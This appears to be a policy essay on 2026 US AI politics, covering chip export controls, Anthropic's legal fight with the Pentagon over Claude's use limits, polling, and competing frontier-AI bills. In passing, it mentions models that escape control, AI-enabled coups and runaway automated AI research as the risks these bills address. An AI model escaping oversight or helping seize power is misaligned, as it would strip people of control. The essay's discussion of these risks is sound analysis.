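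Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats applied opposing pressure during Xi Jinping's visit in September. Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about Trump's dealings with Xi, and Warren asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

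TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales* reports that Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify in June and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters. He appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, after losing and regaining his job in a scandal. The scandal partly concerned his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not believe she was a spy.

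Huang told the committee that, "regretfully," he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says he had never acknowledged this before. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he denies that Nvidia knowingly diverted chips or broke export rules, and says the company has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any. The Justice Department is also investigating.

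Everyone at the Senate Banking Committee hearing wanted America to win the AI race, including Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who said so. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, objected to companies that put profit ahead of the country. If advanced chips are reaching China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused the administration too. She said that Huang and his friends in the administration "stand to make a lot of money from selling out" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her fear of China is thus tied to her fear of the tech oligarchy.

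Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job at Nvidia, and that JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about Huang's return. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, whose department enforces the export controls, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

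Scott's support removed the last obstacle to including the three measures in the defence bill. He backed them for the first time on the day of the hearing, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bill's December text contains language from all three, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his earlier bill, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?"

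Nvidia may have less to lose than it did in 2025. Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter. Nvidia also announced, three days before the hearing, that cloud companies abroad would have to use its tracking software, a step towards what the Chip Security Act would require.

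### Who stands where

| Group | Advanced chips for China | AI rules at home |
|---|---|---|
| China hawks, such as Banks and Feith | Strict limits, written into law | Feith favours few; others vary |
| Export supporters, such as Sacks and Nvidia | Sell more, so that the world depends on American technology | Sacks favours few |
| Democrats such as Warren | Strict limits, written into law | Warren wants many more |
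| Anthropic | Strict limits | Some, mainly for frontier labs |

Banks and Warren can work together because the chip bills don't require them to agree on domestic AI rules. Warren told the committee that she wanted to "rein in" AI development and would fight for this in the next Congress, but that people of any view on regulation could oppose arming China's military. Most voters in both parties distrust China, so neither senator risks much with their own party. The alliance would be harder to sustain on a bill about winning the AI race, which matters much more to Republicans.

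The right is split more over whom to trust with the decision than over how dangerous China is. Export supporters would leave it to the president and, to some extent, to companies that know the market. Hawks have seen the president reverse himself on the H20 and approve the H200, and they want a law that he can't easily change. Their distrust of a Republican administration on this subject gives them something in common with the governors who opposed the moratorium, though they want power to go to Congress rather than the states.

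### Do companies use China to escape rules?

The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of an AI race with China helps AI companies because they can ask the government for support, they can describe any attempt to hold them accountable as harmful to the nation, and they become too strategically important to fail. It says people with industry motives used the race argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill.

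Transformer gives more examples of the tech industry citing competition with China. In 2018, after a scandal over users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that strict rules on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz said that California's SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

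The Defense Department's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and the data company Scale AI pushed for more spending and won contracts. But the war in Ukraine and the rapid progress of AI could also explain the increase.

This is strong evidence that companies bring up China when it suits them, but weaker evidence that the argument decides policy, since the moratorium's supporters used it constantly and lost 99 to 1. A company's warning about China can also be true even if the company profits from it.

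The chip controls are the hardest case for critics who say that fear of China simply serves the industry, because Congress is about to restrict Nvidia's sales. AI Now accepts that the race has become a "double-edged sword" that left Nvidia and Oracle, which sells cloud computing, "deeply unhappy". But other companies may gain, because controls hold back the Chinese competitors of American frontier labs. Anthropic has called for tighter controls. Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, and each recommends the policy that would help its own business. Both may be sincere, but a company's appeal to competition with China is weak evidence that the policy it recommends is wise.

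Transformer also traces Biden's controls partly to research groups that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The article is more credible on this point because it criticises its funder's allies.

Critics also claim that China isn't really racing towards AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through ordinary industries and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led AGI project would probably require. Chinese labs have also raised much less money than American ones. The start-up Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

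Hawks can answer some of this. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to it. China's low spending on computing may also result from export controls. Feith notes that leaders of Chinese AI companies publicly complain about a shortage of chips, which they would have less reason to do if they didn't want to build bigger models. His fear of AI-assisted state power doesn't depend on China wanting AGI, because the widespread use of AI that the AI+ Initiative aims for is enough for surveillance.

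Feith also denies that hawks are inconsistent in wanting light rules at home and strict controls abroad. The United States believed in free enterprise during the Cold War, he says, but "would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union". This is a good defence of chip controls, but it gives no reason to avoid rules at home. If Huawei can produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as the United States, as Feith's figures suggest, a law requiring American labs to publish their safety plans is unlikely to make America lose its lead. A hawk could reply that a lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in models. Chinese labs can narrow the gap by smuggling chips, renting them, or using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. But those are reasons for better security and enforcement at American companies, which would require some rules.

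Finally, critics worry that a race could become real because both sides believe in it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant said there that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety limits. The two governments have since considered official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead them for the United States, had written that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

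## Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but in early 2026 it refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human decision. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei feared that AI would let the government watch its own citizens in ways that existing law was never written to prevent.

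### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but always ruled out the two uses that later caused the dispute.

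Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow them.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". It gave up most of them but kept those on weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his main point was that the law had not caught up with AI. The argument about weapons could stop applying as models improve, while the one about surveillance is a judgement about civil liberties, on which a software company has less obvious expertise.

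On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Yet the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either barred purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over who would decide on future uses, and neither side had much to lose in the short term by conceding.

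Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

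Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

The Pentagon had some reason to worry about a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander might not have time to call during an operation. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, says press reports in the court record link this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the executive's questioning as a sign that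 Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

### The punishment

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He also ordered every company that did business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He said that "the ideological whims of Big Tech" would never hold American troops hostage, which is close to how populist Republicans usually talk about Google or Meta.

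No American company is known to have received this label before, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The Pentagon formally applied it on 3 March under two laws. Michael was still negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its official letter, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Agencies including the Treasury and NASA began ending their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. On 9 March it sued in two courts, because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, review decisions under one of the laws.

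### Anthropic wins in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one of the two designations while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers.

Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

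On 27 August, Lin gave her final ruling and sided with Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Several facts persuaded her:

- Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave the company high security clearances.
- Michael's four-page memo, the government's only written justification, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
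- Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal, before officials had done the paperwork.
- In April, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which is hard to square with a real fear of sabotage.

The government also gave up some of its main arguments. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, but by the summer the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

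### The Pentagon wins in Washington

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

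The result was not very surprising. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust in the company might be enough to justify the label.

The two courts were applying different laws, and they also read some of the same events differently:

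| Question | Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, which Congress passed after a 2010 review of threats to military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
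| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, since nothing was urgent | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Did the Pentagon need to try milder measures? | Yes, and nothing showed that it had considered any | It could make a "clean break" |

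The two laws' definitions explain much of the difference between the rulings. Lin read Section 3252 as covering hidden attacks, such as malicious code, and thought a company that openly insists on its contract terms is not a saboteur. Katsas agreed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, the narrower law, so both courts could be right on this point.

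Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a major reason for the penalties, whereas the appeals court majority found no causal link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion. They differed partly because they were judging different acts. Lin also had to rule on Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts, which contain the angriest language and the widest bans. The appeals court looked only at the decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much more like an ordinary choice of supplier. But the same officials made both designations in the same week, so the judges also seem to have disagreed about how far to trust the government's account of its motives.

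Lin and the majority also gave different weight to the technology. Anthropic can't alter or switch off a copy of Claude once the military has installed it, and Lin noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version and decide when to use it. The majority replied that the military can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic will train. That is true, but the military depends in the same way on every company that sells it AI, and Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to sign.

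Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the 2018 law too broadly. In her view, "manipulate" covers only deceptive acts meant to cause harm, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Republican presidents appointed all three judges (George H. W. Bush chose Henderson, and Trump chose Katsas and Rao), so the court did not split along party lines.

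### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

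The petition was still pending in late November, so Anthropic entered December with one designation set aside and the other in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling struck down the bans on the rest of the government using Claude and on contractors doing unrelated business with the company. Both rulings could face years of appeals.

The administration has not been united either. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed to cast doubt on it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

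### Conservatives on both sides

Conservatives had good reasons to support either the Pentagon or Anthropic. One tradition on the right is to defer to the president on military matters, and another is to distrust officials who punish a private business for what it says.

*No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, written for the conservative magazine National Review after the court's order in April, called the supply chain label "plain old bullying" and argued that nobody seriously believed Anthropic would sabotage the country. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also criticised the government. The libertarian Cato Institute signed a brief for Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the industry-linked Chamber of Progress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-friendly right,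 joined another brief, as did Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review. But he objects that Lin overlooked the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Eastman (2026) read the September ruling in much the same way in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection.

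On the left, the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Federation of Teachers supported Anthropic, although teachers' unions fund campaigns against the AI industry. Retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs for the company. But court filings are a poor guide to public opinion, and Thayer's side was far more popular among Republican voters.

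### What the polls found

Two polls covered the dispute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, paid Morning Consult to survey 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the government announced the penalties. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) gives results for Republicans and Democrats but not for independents. For *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from 8 to 12 March.

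| View | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees | ITIF | 65% | 73% | Not given | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, rather than having to give the military full access | ITIF | 43% | 58% | Not given | 15 |
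| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (asked of people aware of the dispute) | ITIF | 39% | 57% | Not given | 18 |
| Sides with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | Change Research | 14% | 78% | 60% | 64 |

On the last question, 62% of Republicans, 4% of Democrats and 17% of independents sided with Hegseth. Voters overall preferred Anthropic by 47% to 31%. Republicans were much more evenly split on the penalty in the ITIF poll, where 44% of those aware of the dispute thought it was necessary for national security and 39% called it overreach.

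Support for company limits fell in both parties when ITIF spelled out the trade-off, by 22 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, as one would expect when a question adds a drawback to an appealing principle. On the final question, the Republican figure fell by another 29 points, while the Democratic figure rose by 20. A stronger argument for the military should have moved both parties in the same direction, even if by different amounts. The simplest explanation is that people responded to a party cue, since many who had no firm view on military contracts had one on Trump's defence secretary.

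Republicans' views on the limits Anthropic wanted also suggest that they were following a cue. In the ITIF poll, 81% of both Republicans and Democrats said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. 71% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats thought that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution. Most Republicans agreed with much of what Anthropic was asking for, but few took its side a couple of weeks later.

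These polls, however, can't prove that Hegseth's name caused the change. One sampled adults and the other registered voters, and ITIF asked its question about the penalty only of people who had heard of the dispute. Trump's attack on Anthropic and the formal designation came between the two surveys, and Anthropic sued while the second was under way. Some Republicans may have changed their views because of that news rather than the poll's wording, though the news could also have worked as a party cue.

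Change Research's wording also differed in telling people that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth believed AI companies had a duty to support national defence "without conditions". People could have answered as they did because they disliked Hegseth's absolute position, or because they thought a company should accept its customer's terms. One Republican-leaning view among the comments was that Anthropic had taken the government's money and couldn't complain afterwards, which a person could believe under any president.

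Some of the division predates the penalties. ITIF found that 54% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, and that 35% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats were willing to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Real disagreement over military power therefore explains at least part of the gap.

A better test would randomly assign people in one sample to see the same question with or without Hegseth's name, as researchers have done in experiments on other party cues. A third version naming a Democratic defence secretary would also help. If Republicans moved towards Anthropic in that version and Democrats moved away, the case for a party cue would be much stronger.

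Most people also knew little about the dispute. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it, and only 12% had heard a lot. People with so little information have more reason to rely on a familiar name.

### Should companies or elected officials set the limits?

Hegseth's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but the public can't vote out the head of Anthropic. Soldiers also need to know that their equipment will work. One man told Change Research that Anthropic was like a fork maker that forbids people to use its forks right-handed. Amodei accepts part of Hegseth's argument, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

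Anthropic, though, knows a good deal about when Claude fails, while a fork maker knows little more about forks than its customers do. It is also fairly normal for a supplier to warn a customer against an unsafe use. The fork comparison works better against the limit on surveillance, because Anthropic would object to that use even if Claude worked perfectly.

"All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Government lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and much surveillance is secret, so a court may never review it. Lawmakers wrote many of the existing rules when officials lacked the staff to go through everyone's records. An American agency could use legally obtained data to track individuals in the way that David Feith fears from Beijing.

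In an ordinary market, nobody would need to settle the question, because Anthropic would state its terms and the Pentagon could reject them and buy from somebody else. Lin said the Pentagon was free to do that, and Hegseth had boasted of having "many other vendors". Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

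The market answer works only while both sides are free to refuse a deal. If the government can blacklist a company for rejecting its terms, as Henderson feared, suppliers lose much of that freedom. If the few frontier labs all imposed the same limits, the military would have no alternative supplier, and a handful of executives would in effect be writing defence policy. Forethought's worry about AI-enabled coups applies to both cases. A would-be strongman still needs the cooperation of any company that can refuse, but Forethought also lists the heads of AI companies among the people who might seize power.

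Some critics on the left want neither Anthropic nor Hegseth to set the limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. A company can drop its limits when it needs money or gets new leaders, its rivals may never adopt them, and officials can reinterpret their own rules. These critics want Congress to pass limits that bind every supplier and every administration. Someone who holds this view can still support Anthropic in court, because opposing the punishment doesn't require trusting the company to protect the public.

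The weakness of this position is that Congress had passed no such law when the Pentagon set its deadline, and somebody had to decide what the contract would say. A law would also need inspectors with access to classified work, or officials could ignore it without anyone finding out.

Many voters seem to want neither AI companies nor the military to decide alone. When Change Research asked what should happen if a company objects to a military use of its AI, 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use the technology anyway, and 23% wanted the two to work out a compromise. Many of those who chose "something else" called for congressional oversight. ITIF asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, and 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, compared with 14% each for the military and AI companies.

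## The federal bills of 2026 and whom each would empower

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to oversee frontier labs, all of which would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary answers to the president, so each would also give the Trump administration new powers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills: the FRONTIER Act, now sponsored by the Democratic representative Lori Trahan; the MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff; and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. The table adds two proposals from Bernie Sanders, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and Trump's executive order of 2 June, which is the only one of the seven in force.

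| Measure | Whom it would restrain | Who would gain authority | Checks on that authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's June order | Frontier labs that agree to take part | The White House and federal agencies | Companies can decline; the order gives no licensing power; a later president can revoke it |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier labs | The Commerce Department and the outside evaluators it licenses | Evaluators from outside government; public comment on new rules; stronger state laws survive |
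| MONITOR Act | Frontier labs | The Commerce Department, which must approve each release | Evaluators from outside government; stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier labs, including their internal research | The commerce secretary and government testers | A promise of due process; stronger state laws survive; most powers start after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier labs, and officials who want to block a model | Federal judges and evaluators who certify themselves | Judges owe officials no deference; only Congress can tighten the rules |
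| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anyone building superintelligent AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Congress itself lists the forbidden traits |
| Sanders's ownership plan | The owners of the largest AI companies | Whoever controls the public's 50% | Private owners keep the other half |

### What the administration can already do

Trump's June order relies on voluntary cooperation. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), published two days later, described the White House as sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies.

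Officials have used more power than the order gives them. The Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the models were so good at hacking. According to Hashim and colleagues, a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration now does. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

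Lieu was promoting his own bill, so his office had a reason to make the government's existing tools look clumsy. But Congress wrote export laws to control what leaves the country, and a lab that loses a model under one of them may have no clear safety standard to meet to get it back. Without a new law, an administration would therefore improvise, whereas a well-written law could limit both presidents and labs.

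### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That version, the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote.

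The duties depend on a developer's size. Every covered company has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed evaluator judge whether its precautions are adequate |

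A company falls into a tier only if it meets both tests, so a lab with rich investors but no customers would fall into neither tier, however much it spent.

The under secretary would license evaluators. Applicants would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and explain how they would test a lab's precautions. Evaluators would lose their licence if models they approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the problem and the lab had ignored them. This would give them a reason to be strict, but the licensing system would also make them depend on a political appointee. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that new technology had made an evaluator's methods obsolete. Officials need this power because AI changes quickly, but a dishonest one could use it to get rid of an evaluator who had cleared a company the official opposed.

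Other parts of the July text would make abuse harder. The under secretary must let the public comment on new rules, and may raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so officials couldn't lower a threshold to cover a small lab they disliked. They could raise one to exempt a favoured lab, but that would also exempt every smaller lab. State attorneys general can also sign up to receive reports made under the act, so an administration would struggle to hide a damaging report.

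The bill defines "catastrophic risk" fairly narrowly. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and government lawyers would usually decide what is lawful, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The bill would therefore do little about a president who used AI to watch citizens within the letter of the law, though it might stop a model that helps terrorists.

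The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-friendly group on the right, backed the July bill, including its provision for suspending a model's development or deployment. Capitol Releases carries endorsements from Alliance for a Better Future and Andrew Freedman of Fathom. Freedman wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because he thinks fixed rules would soon be out of date.

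The main objection to the July bill was that it would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the June draft behind the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its broader preemption. Trahan's November revision, which drops that preemption, has no Republican sponsor yet, though she says she is still talking to Obernolte.

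### Licences and government testers

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a lab to get officials' approval before releasing a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the lab release it unless officials stopped it. Under MONITOR, a regulator could therefore hold a model back by never answering the application, without having to defend a refusal, unless the law set a deadline.

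In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He also welcomed that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", which critics of regulatory capture would take as a warning. David Sacks's complaint about a "DMV for AI" applies to MONITOR more than to the other two bills.

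The SAFE AI Act goes further than MONITOR in most other ways. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before a company used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. FRONTIER and MONITOR leave the testing to outside organisations, and FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

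SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a lab's models gain new abilities. The center could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Of all the powers in these bills, these most directly address the fear that one lab will automate its own work and get far ahead of the others. They would also let officials decide how quickly each lab may improve its models.

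One of SAFE's remedies depends much less on the administration. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. If a runaway model damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital might win compensation even if the commerce secretary was friendly with the developer.

The bill's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy talks about "an outside set of eyes" and leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, is one of the Republican Skeptics of AI, so Maloy takes less of a risk at home than many of her colleagues would.

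Hashim and colleagues see the bill's biggest problem as the gap between the commerce secretary's emergency powers, which would be available almost immediately, and most of its other measures, which would start only after 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends. Until then, his commerce secretary could issue emergency orders without most of the standards and testing that are supposed to guide them.

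### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft that includes all of these requirements but has weak enforcement.

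Under this bill, evaluators would certify themselves and would not need a licence or have to meet any standards. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An evaluator that did so would probably gain customers, whereas under the July FRONTIER bill it could lose its licence.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

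The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the California law that Anthropic supported in 2025. It would bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or safe models, and only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak.

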